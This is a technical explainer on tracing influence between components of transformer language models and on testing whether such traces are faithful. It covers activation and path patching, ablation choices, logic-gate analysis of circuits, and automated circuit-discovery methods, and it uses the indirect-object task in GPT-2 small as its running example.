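# Tracing influence between components of a neural network, and testing whether the trace is faithful

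## What is traced, and what makes a trace faithful

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of this work consists of tracing influence. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and maps which parts of the network affect which later parts and how those effects reach the output. Researchers want such maps to find the causes of errors and to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs. Both uses require the map to match the network. A wrong map can look as convincing as a right one, so researchers also need a way to test their maps.

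### The transformer as a computation graph

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would fit next. A transformer first turns each input token into a vector, called its embedding, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small network that processes each position separately.

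Each component adds its output to a running total at its position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any point, the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs add up. A component in layer 9 can therefore read the output of a head in layer 2 directly, unless a layer in between has deleted it.

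This structure makes the transformer a computation graph, a directed graph whose nodes are components. An edge runs from one component to any other that reads the stream after the first has written to it, and the message on the edge is the first component's output. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) gives the size of this graph for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use as a test subject. The graph has 158 nodes (144 attention heads, 12 MLP blocks, the input and the logits) and roughly 32,000 edges. There are so many edges because every component feeds everything downstream of it, and each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value, explained below) with edges of their own.

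An edge in this graph shows only that one component could pass information to another. Each head works with a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can use parts that do not overlap, so that the edge between them carries nothing that matters. Tracing influence means finding the edges that do matter for a behaviour. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim carries out that behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, because the resulting subgraph depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures success.

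### What an attention weight is

At each token position, an attention head forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position up to and including that one. The comparisons yield nonnegative attention weights that sum to one. The head also forms a value vector at every position, averages the value vectors using these weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

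An attention weight of 0.6 on the token "Mary" means that 60% of the average comes from the value vector at that position. The weight doesn't show what the value vector contains, what the output matrix does to it, or whether any later component uses the result. Elhage and colleagues describe the choice of which positions to read from as completely separable from the choice of what to move.

### The running example: indirect object identification

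The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named this task indirect object identification and traced how GPT-2 small performs it. The task suits tracing because the right answer is one token, given by a short rule: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

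The sentence above is a clean prompt, one that produces the behaviour. The corrupted prompt keeps the grammar but changes the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues replace the original names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one answer. Khadka instead swaps a name so that the right answer changes, which gives the model evidence for a different answer rather than removing the evidence.

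Wang and colleagues measure the behaviour with the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Its mean in GPT-2 small was 3.56 over 100,000 clean prompts. On a prompt with exactly that difference, the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". The right name had a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%. The logit difference doesn't account for the probability the model gives to words other than the two names.

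The circuit contains 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others pass this information to the last position, where it steers the Name Mover Heads away from "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name to the output. Another class, the Negative Name Mover Heads, also attends to the names but pushes the output away from the name it attends to, so attention weights alone can't distinguish these two classes.

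### Direct, indirect and total effect

Suppose a graph has three nodes: a component A, a later component B, and the output. Switching A on adds 2 to the output through a direct edge and also activates B, which adds another 3. A's direct effect is therefore 2, its indirect effect is 3, and its total effect is 5. If a researcher switches A off and lets B respond, the output falls by 5. If the researcher instead holds B at the value it had when A was on, the output falls by 2. Both measurements are correct, so a map of these effects will mislead readers unless it is labeled with the kind of effect it shows.

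The general definitions come from Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that dates from 2001. Write Y(a, b) for the output when A has value a and B has value b, and B(a) for the value that B takes by itself when A has value a. For a change of A from 0 to 1:

- the total effect is Y(1, B(1)) − Y(0, B(0));
- the direct effect is Y(1, B(0)) − Y(0, B(0)), with B kept where it was before the change;
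- the indirect effect is Y(0, B(1)) − Y(0, B(0)), with A left alone and B given the value it would have taken had A changed.

In medicine the indirect effect is hard to measure. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin acts on the disease. To isolate the effect that comes through the aspirin, a doctor would have to withhold the drug and give each patient the dose of aspirin they would have taken on the drug, but nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies the definitions to neurons and attention heads, where this problem doesn't arise. A researcher can run the model on "The nurse said that", run it again on "The man said that", and copy one neuron's value from the second run into the first.

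Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but generally not in nonlinear ones. For example, suppose the output is 5 when A and B are both on and 0 otherwise, and B switches on whenever A does. The total effect of switching A on is 5. With B held off, switching A on leaves the output at 0, so the direct effect is 0. With A held off, switching B on also leaves the output at 0, so the indirect effect is 0. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, which here is switching A from on to off. That reverse indirect effect is −5, so the total is 0 − (−5) = 5. The measured effects can therefore depend on whether an experiment goes from clean to corrupted or from corrupted to clean. Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects roughly summed to the total for gender bias in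 GPT-2, which they called surprising in a nonlinear model, but this may not hold for other behaviours.

In the running example, the Name Mover Heads have the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues disabled all of them at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, had caused this redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation, again partial, in a language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. A component can thus have a large direct effect and a small total effect, and a researcher who looks only at the total will miss it.

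The term "indirect effect" has different meanings in different papers. Vig and colleagues treat the edit to the input as the cause and the component as the mediator, so their indirect effect is the influence that flows from the input through that component. Wang and colleagues treat the component itself as the cause, so their indirect effect is the part of its influence that passes through other heads. Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, measures an indirect effect in Vig and colleagues' sense and a total effect in Wang and colleagues' sense. What counts as "direct" also depends on which components are nodes in the graph. Wang and colleagues count a path through an MLP block as direct because their graph has only attention heads as nodes.

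### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A map with a thick arrow from "Mary" to the answer will seem plausible to English speakers whether or not GPT-2 small computes the answer that way.

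Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights parts of a model's input. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's computation. Human ratings and user performance therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out comparing explanations with human-written labels, since a good method has to explain the model's mistakes too. They make no exception for models whose makers call them inherently interpretable.

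*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one network turns a model's activations into text and a second network reconstructs the activations from that text. Such a system could fail by learning a private code that no person can read, even though it allows perfect reconstruction.

Researchers cannot look up the process by which a model reached its output and compare it with a map, so they test faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the results of these proxies can vary across tasks and models. For maps of influence, the usable definition of faithfulness is agreement between the map's scores and the model's behaviour under stated interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, likewise rates evidence from interventions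 above evidence from observation alone.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn this into a formal definition with two conditions. They define faithfulness relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. The first condition, agreement, requires the scores to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

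|observed change in the logit − predicted change| ≤ ξ

If a map gives component A in the three-node graph a total effect of 5, and ξ is 0.5, switching A off must lower the output by between 4.5 and 5.5.

The second condition, validity, requires that training prepared the model for the altered state. If a researcher replaces a word with a vector of zeros and the training data included no such inputs, the output will change, but the change may be due to the unusual input rather than the loss of what the word contributed. Madsen and colleagues avoid this problem by training a model to fill in masked tokens, so that inputs with masked words are common in training.

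Validity is a demanding condition, and it suits the product of Guide Labs, the company behind the paper, better than it suits ordinary models. GPT-2 small, for example, was not trained to work with one head's output taken from a different sentence. For ordinary models, validity works best as a matter of degree, because an activation that the model produces on real text is closer to what it encountered in training than a zero is. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads' outputs to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over corrupted prompts.

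The same paper from Guide Labs distinguishes causal faithfulness, whether a unit's score predicts the effects of interventions, from semantic faithfulness, whether its label accurately describes what it encodes. For example, a unit labeled "sports" might also encode gender. Its score could still correctly predict the effect of every edit, so checking scores against interventions doesn't test whether the labels are accurate.

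### Why a claim of faithfulness needs its conditions

A claim that a map is faithful has no definite content until it names the interventions, the prompts and the tolerance.

The result of a faithfulness test can depend on the intervention used. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares reference circuits with edited versions of equal size and checks whether a faithfulness test ranks them in the order of their behaviour on held-out data. On indirect object identification, the test misranked the reference and edited circuits in 33.9% of comparisons when it replaced the excluded parts with average values, and in 3.9% when it replaced them with zeros. The noisy results from using zeros in the 2022 work might suggest the opposite, so no choice of intervention is safe by default.

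The choice of prompts matters as much. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence in which "Mary" occurs a second time, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher on 23.4% of prompts. Some heads in the circuit attended to the extra "Mary", a pattern that could not appear on the original prompts. Even the basic success rate should be reported with its conditions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on its own run of the task. The 2022 paper reports 99.3%, counting a success whenever the model scores the right name above the one wrong name.

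A map simplifies the network, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard, and they call for degrees of faithfulness, stated for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. Wang and colleagues' circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when they ablate everything outside it. Whether 87% is enough depends on the circuit's intended use.

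### The task in order

To produce a map, researchers first fix a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure. They then choose the units, which may be whole heads and MLP blocks, heads at single token positions, or learned features inside a component. This choice limits what the map can show. Wang and colleagues left MLP blocks out of their graph after finding that GPT-2 small still performed the task well when any single block except the first was disabled. When all the later blocks were disabled together, the model could not do the task at all, so part of the mechanism lies outside their circuit.

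Next, the researcher estimates influence by scoring each component or edge. The most direct way is to intervene on each one and measure the result. Methods that need less compute approximate that measurement or replace it with something the model computes anyway, such as attention weights. The researcher then extracts a map from the scores, usually by discarding edges until only a small subgraph remains that still performs the behaviour. The last step is to test the map under interventions and on prompts that were not used to make it.

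## Measuring one component's effect by changing it

Activation patching is the most direct way to measure a component's effect. It replaces the component's output with the output it had when the same model ran on a slightly different prompt. The difference between the two prompts determines what information the swap changes.

### Activation patching step by step

In the running example, which ends with "John gave a drink to", Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupt the prompt by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Patching one attention head then takes four steps:

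1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt and store the head's output.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logits.
3. Patched run: run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored clean value. All later components compute from the altered value.
4. Measured change: compare the patched run with the other two.

With LD for the logit difference, the usual score is

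effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the head's score is 3.5 / 7 = 0.5.

The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest. Testing every head and MLP block in GPT-2 small takes 156 patched runs per prompt pair, and many more if each token position is patched separately. Gradient estimates can replace most of these runs but are less accurate. Zhang and Nanda averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

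The scores depend heavily on the prompt pair. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the original prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that handle the language. Components that behave the same on both prompts score zero, even if the model could not do the task without them. For example, if two prompts ending in "the leader of" differ only in whether they name Angela Merkel or Joe Biden, patching between them will not reveal the components that represent that the answer should be a country.

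When Zhang and Nanda searched for the known circuit by corrupting the second "John", their sweeps missed most of the three Name Mover Heads. When they changed the first two names instead, almost every variant of the method found all three. A low score therefore shows only that a component carries little of the difference between two particular prompts, so it is worth trying several kinds of corruption before discarding the component.

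### Path patching

Activation patching changes what every later component receives, so it can't show which connection mattered. Suppose patching a head A changes the output, and a later head B reads from A. A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching can't distinguish these two structures.

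Path patching separates direct and indirect effects by changing only A's contribution to B's input. That input is a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can subtract A's clean output and add its corrupted output without editing any other component's input. In the three-node graph of the previous section, ordinary patching of A gives the total effect of 5, patching only the edge from A to the output gives the direct effect of 2, and patching only the edge from A to B gives the indirect effect of 3.

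Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the indirect object identification circuit. Their version uses four runs to measure one connection, from A to B. The first two store the clean and corrupted activations. The third changes A while holding the other attention heads at their stored values, and records what B would receive. The fourth gives B that recorded input and lets the effect carry through the rest of the network.

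Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, object that this still mixes several routes. Once B's output has changed, the change spreads to everything that reads from B, so the score for the edge from A to B includes every route from B to the output. Their method, whose name stands for Isolating Path Effects, follows a single route from the input to the logits. Write f for the function that a component computes and x for its normal input. To remove the route a → b → c → logits, the method computes

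Δa = −f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

and adds Δc to the residual stream just before the logits. Each component on the route sees only the change passed on by the one before it, and everything off the route keeps its normal value. To replace the route's information instead of deleting it, Δa becomes the difference between a's output on the corrupted prompt and its output on the clean one.

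A network contains too many routes to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues build routes backwards from the logits and extend only those with an effect above a threshold. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they recovered 97.5% of the components in the known circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. The method did worse on Qwen-2.5, a newer model with more layers, and they suspect the search covered too few routes there.

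### Noising, denoising and logic gates

The four steps above describe denoising, which puts clean values into a corrupted run. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component's clean value is sufficient to restore the behaviour when everything else starts out corrupted, while noising tests whether that value is necessary to maintain the behaviour when everything else starts out clean.

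The two tests can give opposite answers. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with a component C that reads from A and B and is the only one feeding the output. If C is an AND gate, it switches on only when A and B both carry their clean values. If C is an OR gate, either clean value is enough. The table shows what happens when a researcher patches A alone, and adds a third case, an ADDER gate, in which A and B make separate, equal contributions.

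| Gate | Noising A (B stays clean) | Denoising A (B stays corrupted) |
|---|---|---|
| AND | C switches off: full effect | C stays off: no effect |
| OR | C stays on: no effect | C switches on: full effect |
| ADDER | C loses half its value | C regains half its value |

A missing effect is therefore easy to misread. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output after denoising to mean that the model encoded the relevant information elsewhere. In the AND gate that conclusion would be wrong, because A does carry relevant information, but restoring A changes C only if B also has its clean value.

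A large effect under denoising can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, because the answer fails without any one of them. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already reflects the head and both words, so restoring that value alone is enough. High denoising scores in late layers thus show that the information is present there, but the model may have computed it much earlier.

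### What combining both directions finds

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used these asymmetries to classify the edges of real circuits. The paper found one circuit by noising and another by denoising. It classified edges that appeared only in the noising circuit as AND, those only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER.

To check the logic, they built a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. A final function m of the heads' sum x then acts as a gate:

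AND: m(x) = ReLU(x − 1)

OR: m(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With both heads on, x is 2 and both gates output 1. With one head removed, x is 1, so the AND gate outputs 0 while the OR gate still outputs 1. The ADDER gate uses ReLU(x), with one head's output changed to 1.5, so removing either head lowers the gate's output by the amount that head contributed.

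Chen and colleagues took components in GPT-2 small with two incoming edges of the same class and measured how much effect on the output remained after ablating one edge. They measured the effect in KL divergence, which is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The effect fell from 0.50 to between 0.02 and 0.04 for AND edges, barely changed for OR edges (from 0.28 to 0.27), and fell from 0.65 to between 0.32 and 0.36 for ADDER edges. These results fit the three gates well, but some of the agreement follows from the researchers having sorted the edges by their responses to noising and denoising.

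The gates were also consistent with the known circuit for indirect object identification. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions. For instance, Name Mover Heads needed input both from heads that detect the repeated name and from S-Inhibition Heads, which steer them away from that name. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, which suggests that those heads are interchangeable.

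Most automated searches for circuits use noising alone, so they tend to miss OR edges. A circuit with one edge from each OR gate can still perform the task, but removing that circuit leaves the gates' other edges in place. Chen and colleagues therefore tested completeness by measuring how badly the network performs without the circuit. They ran three search methods with noising, with denoising and with both. ACDC tests edges one at a time and discards those with little effect, EAP estimates the effects from gradients, and Edge Pruning learns which edges to keep. The table shows GPT-2 small's accuracy on indirect object identification after a 1,000-edge circuit is removed. Lower accuracy means a more complete circuit.

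| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 40% | 34% | 33% |
| EAP | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Edge Pruning | 32% | 27% | 26% |

Most of the improvement over noising comes from denoising. Combining the two adds only a small gain, which in KL divergence is often within the stated spread of 0.1 between runs. The main evidence for combining them comes from the opposite test, which keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. In that test, circuits found by denoising alone did clearly worse than those found by noising, because they lack AND edges, while circuits found using both did about as well as those found by noising. The combined search takes at most twice as much computation.

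The classification into gates is less certain than the completeness result. It assumes that the noising and denoising circuits have about the same number of edges. If the noising circuit is larger, ADDER edges at its margin look like AND edges. There may also be gates that don't fit the scheme, such as an XOR gate, which responds when exactly one of its inputs is on.

### Logit difference, probability or KL divergence

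The logit difference suits patching because what a component adds to the residual stream translates almost directly into an addition to the logits. It also cancels out the effect of components that raise the logits of all names equally. These components matter for producing a name but not for choosing between "Mary" and "John".

Probability responds unevenly to changes in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also can't fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found this with head 11.10 (head 10 in layer 11), one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads. In their corrupted runs, the original right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching head 11.10 lowered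 it by 0.022, which was below the detection threshold of about 0.027. They did detect the head when they used the logit difference. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability dropped to 0.0005, and they missed both negative heads using probability.

The choice of metric can also change where a computation seems to take place. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The last token of the subject had 4.33 times the total effect of the subject's middle tokens when they measured the effect by probability, but only 1.22 times when they measured it by logit difference.

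KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution with that of the clean run:

KL(clean ‖ patched) = Σ P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P_patched(t))

where the sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. It registers any departure from the clean output, whether the patch helps or hurts the right answer, and it needs no chosen wrong answer. The price is that it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the task.

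When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it can mislead under denoising. In the corrupted run, the model usually gives the wrong answer a much higher logit than the right one. A patch that only damages the model makes its output more uniform, which lowers the wrong answer's logit and so looks like a partial recovery. Checking the two logits separately reveals this error.

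### The replacement value

A matched corrupted prompt must have the same length and grammar as the original and differ only in the decisive words. For many behaviours nobody knows how to write one, so researchers replace the component's output with a value that works for any task. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on another prompt picked at random.

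Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that replacing a component's output can do. Deletion is the loss of what the component conveyed about the prompt, which is what the researcher wants to measure. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the new value. For example, an output resampled from another prompt may introduce the name "Alice" into a sentence about Mary and John. Zero may be a value that the component never produces, so training has not shaped how later components respond to it.

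Zhang and Nanda measured this kind of damage for Gaussian noise, a corruption that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. This method adds large random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, so it needs no second prompt. On clean prompts, the Name Mover Heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second name with the other name kept this pattern but switched the names' roles. With noise, the heads split their attention between the names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other.

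Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads brought back the full logit difference after a name swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). With noise, one early head also seemed to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had shown that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative, and their models had at most 6 billion parameters.

The type of corruption also affects conclusions about where a model stores facts. With noise, patching the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL shows a clear peak around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda instead used 145 pairs of matched factual prompts, the peak was between a fifth and half as high. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched prompts gave the more concentrated result. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts wherever such pairs exist.

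### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson's own method replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least harm. Let M(x) be the model's normal output on prompt x, and let M(x, a) be its output when component A has the fixed value a. Optimal ablation uses

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)) over the task's prompts

where L measures the difference between the two outputs, here by KL divergence. No formula gives a*, so they start from the component's mean and improve the value by gradient descent. The component's importance is the loss that remains.

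A constant carries no information about the prompt, so replacing a component's output with one deletes everything the output conveyed about the prompt. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. Resampling, for example, uses many different values, and its loss is the average of theirs, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

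Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. For the median component, the table's middle column gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of each method's loss. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched prompts, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Replacement value | Optimal loss as share of this method's loss | Agreement with matched prompts |
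|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |
| Matched corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, then, spoofing accounted for nearly nine tenths of the importance measured under zero ablation. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently, so dividing its scores by nine would not correct them. The choice of ablation method also changes the score of a whole circuit.

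Matched prompts gave almost the same losses as the optimal constant, but they measure something slightly different. A matched prompt keeps most of the original sentence, so its activations still carry information about that sentence. The optimal constant removes that information too, but gradient descent may settle on a value that the component never produces on real text. The low loss shows that the model still predicts well with such a value, but not that the value functions as an absence of information.

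### What optimal ablation changed in locating factual recall

Meng and colleagues looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts by adding noise to the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restoring components one group at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Li and Janson repeated the experiment but replaced the noise with a constant, which they trained on 60% of their prompts and tested on the rest. The average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant.

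The constant located the effect much more precisely than noise did. Li and Janson restored the outputs of five neighbouring attention layers at a time, at the last token of the prompt. With noise, the best group recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, and the groups centred on layers 15 to 23 only 1.7%. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each recovered more than 8% alone.

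The results for single layers are useful because restoring several layers together can inflate an effect. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a group of MLP blocks together produced a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the blocks' separate effects. Grouped results measure the layers' joint effect, which can't be divided among them.

Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each component or group to minimize the shortfall that remained after they restored that component, so the high peaks are partly a product of the method. The low scores in the middle layers are stronger evidence, because those layers scored low even with constants chosen to favour them.

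### Self-repair

Self-repair occurs when later components compensate for a removed one, as the backup heads did for the Name Mover Heads. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate from *The Hydra Effect* that self-repair offsets about 70% of a removed component's effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower it by only 0.6, because later components would restore the other 1.4. A sweep would still detect the head, but might rank it below a less important head that has no backup.

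Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup as an OR gate, which explains why noising understates the effect of the original head, A, and why denoising can help. The comparison is inexact because removing A changes the output of the backup head, B, in self-repair but not in a simple OR gate. A researcher can tell the two apart by recording B's output before and after removing A. Path patching also helps, since patching only the edge from A to the logits leaves B's output unchanged.

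Noising negative heads improves performance. As a result, a circuit that includes half of the helpful heads and none of the negative ones can match the full model's score while missing much of the mechanism. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. Using KL divergence as the metric reduces it by penalising changes in either direction.

### Dormant pathways

Researchers sometimes patch only part of a component's output. They look for a direction in its activation space that seems to encode one feature, and swap only the value along that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that such a patch can change the model's output as if it had changed the feature, even though the model does not normally use that direction.

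For example, suppose a network has three neurons, which take the values (x, 0, x) on input x. The output ignores the first neuron and adds twice the second to the third, so it always equals x. All the information about x reaches the output through the third neuron. The first neuron also has the value x but doesn't affect the output. Changing the second neuron would change the output, but its value is zero for every input, so it carries no information about x.

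The neurons are (1, 0, 1) when x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) when x = 5. Patching the first two neurons together from the x = 5 run into the x = 1 run gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. If the researcher instead patches only the direction in which the first two neurons rise and fall equally, their average has to change from 0.5 to 2.5, so both rise by 2. The neurons become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the input had been 5. The patch used the difference in the first neuron between the two runs to switch on the second neuron, which never switches on in normal use.

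Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in factual recall and in indirect object identification by GPT-2 small. For indirect object identification, they also found a direction that held up, located where the earlier circuit analysis had led them to expect the information, and they did not conclude that patching along directions is useless.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it can also include intuitive and desirable explanations. They also argued that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit, because almost any direction in a real network has some part that doesn't affect the next layer. Having such a part therefore can't by itself discredit an explanation. The three-neuron example still shows that a perfect patching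 score does not prove that the model normally uses the patched direction.

Two checks would catch the error in the example. The first is to patch the whole component. If patching a single direction has a large effect but patching the whole component has none, the direction is suspect. This check can raise a false alarm, because a component may carry two real signals whose effects cancel when patched together. The second check is to remove the part of the direction that later components ignore and patch again. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is zero on both inputs, so the effect disappears.

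## Scoring every connection in a large model

Patching one edge takes one run of the model, so testing every edge takes as many runs as the graph has edges. GPT-2 small's graph has roughly 32,000 edges when each connection is counted once for the whole prompt. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) count each connection separately at every token position and add the edges inside attention heads that carry information between positions. On the indirect object identification task, this gives about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. At 100 runs per second, patching every edge in the Llama-3-8B graph would take about three days for a single pair of prompts.

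Researchers avoid this much computation by skipping some tests, estimating test results from gradients, or training a mask over all edges at once.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 paper, introduced ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which automates the search that earlier researchers carried out by hand. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

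1. Take a component whose outgoing edges have all been dealt with, starting with the logits.
2. Replace the message on one of its incoming edges with the message from the corrupted run.
3. Measure how much this changes the model's output, usually by KL divergence.
4. If the change is below a threshold τ, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move on to the next component.

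A component that has lost all its outgoing edges can no longer affect the output, so there is no need to test its incoming edges. In Khadka's runs on GPT-2 small, ACDC took between 3,400 and 19,900 forward passes per behaviour.

A higher threshold τ removes more edges, which leaves a smaller circuit. Khadka tried three thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 and kept the smallest circuit whose faithfulness, calculated from the KL divergence, was at least 0.9. For indirect object identification, that circuit had 211 edges. For prompts such as "The capital of France is", no circuit reached 0.9, and the best scored 0.72. One possible cause is that the effects of thousands of removed edges, each below the threshold, add up to a large change.

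The result can also depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. At an OR gate with two incoming edges, removing the first one tested has no effect, so ACDC discards it and keeps the one it tests second.

Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, avoid this problem with an evolutionary search. They studied a transformer that takes numerical data and writes a formula to fit it. Their algorithm samples many masks, each of which removes a different set of heads and MLP blocks, and then samples more masks similar to the best ones. Each circuit C receives the score

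F(C) = |C| + 100 × (shortfall below the required performance)

where |C| is its number of components and a lower score is better. When they afterwards tried removing the remaining components one at a time, they rarely found a smaller circuit. Their search covers whole components, and searching over hundreds of thousands of edges in this way would be much harder.

### Edge attribution patching

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the result of every test without carrying it out. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes when a component's input changes slightly. For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v, the score is

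score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v M

where z_u and z′_u are the sender's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, M is the measure of the behaviour, and ∇_v M is the gradient of M with respect to the receiver's input in the clean run. For example, suppose the sender's output has two dimensions and changes by (−2, 1), and the gradient is (0.5, 0.1). The score is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.9, so EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 0.9.

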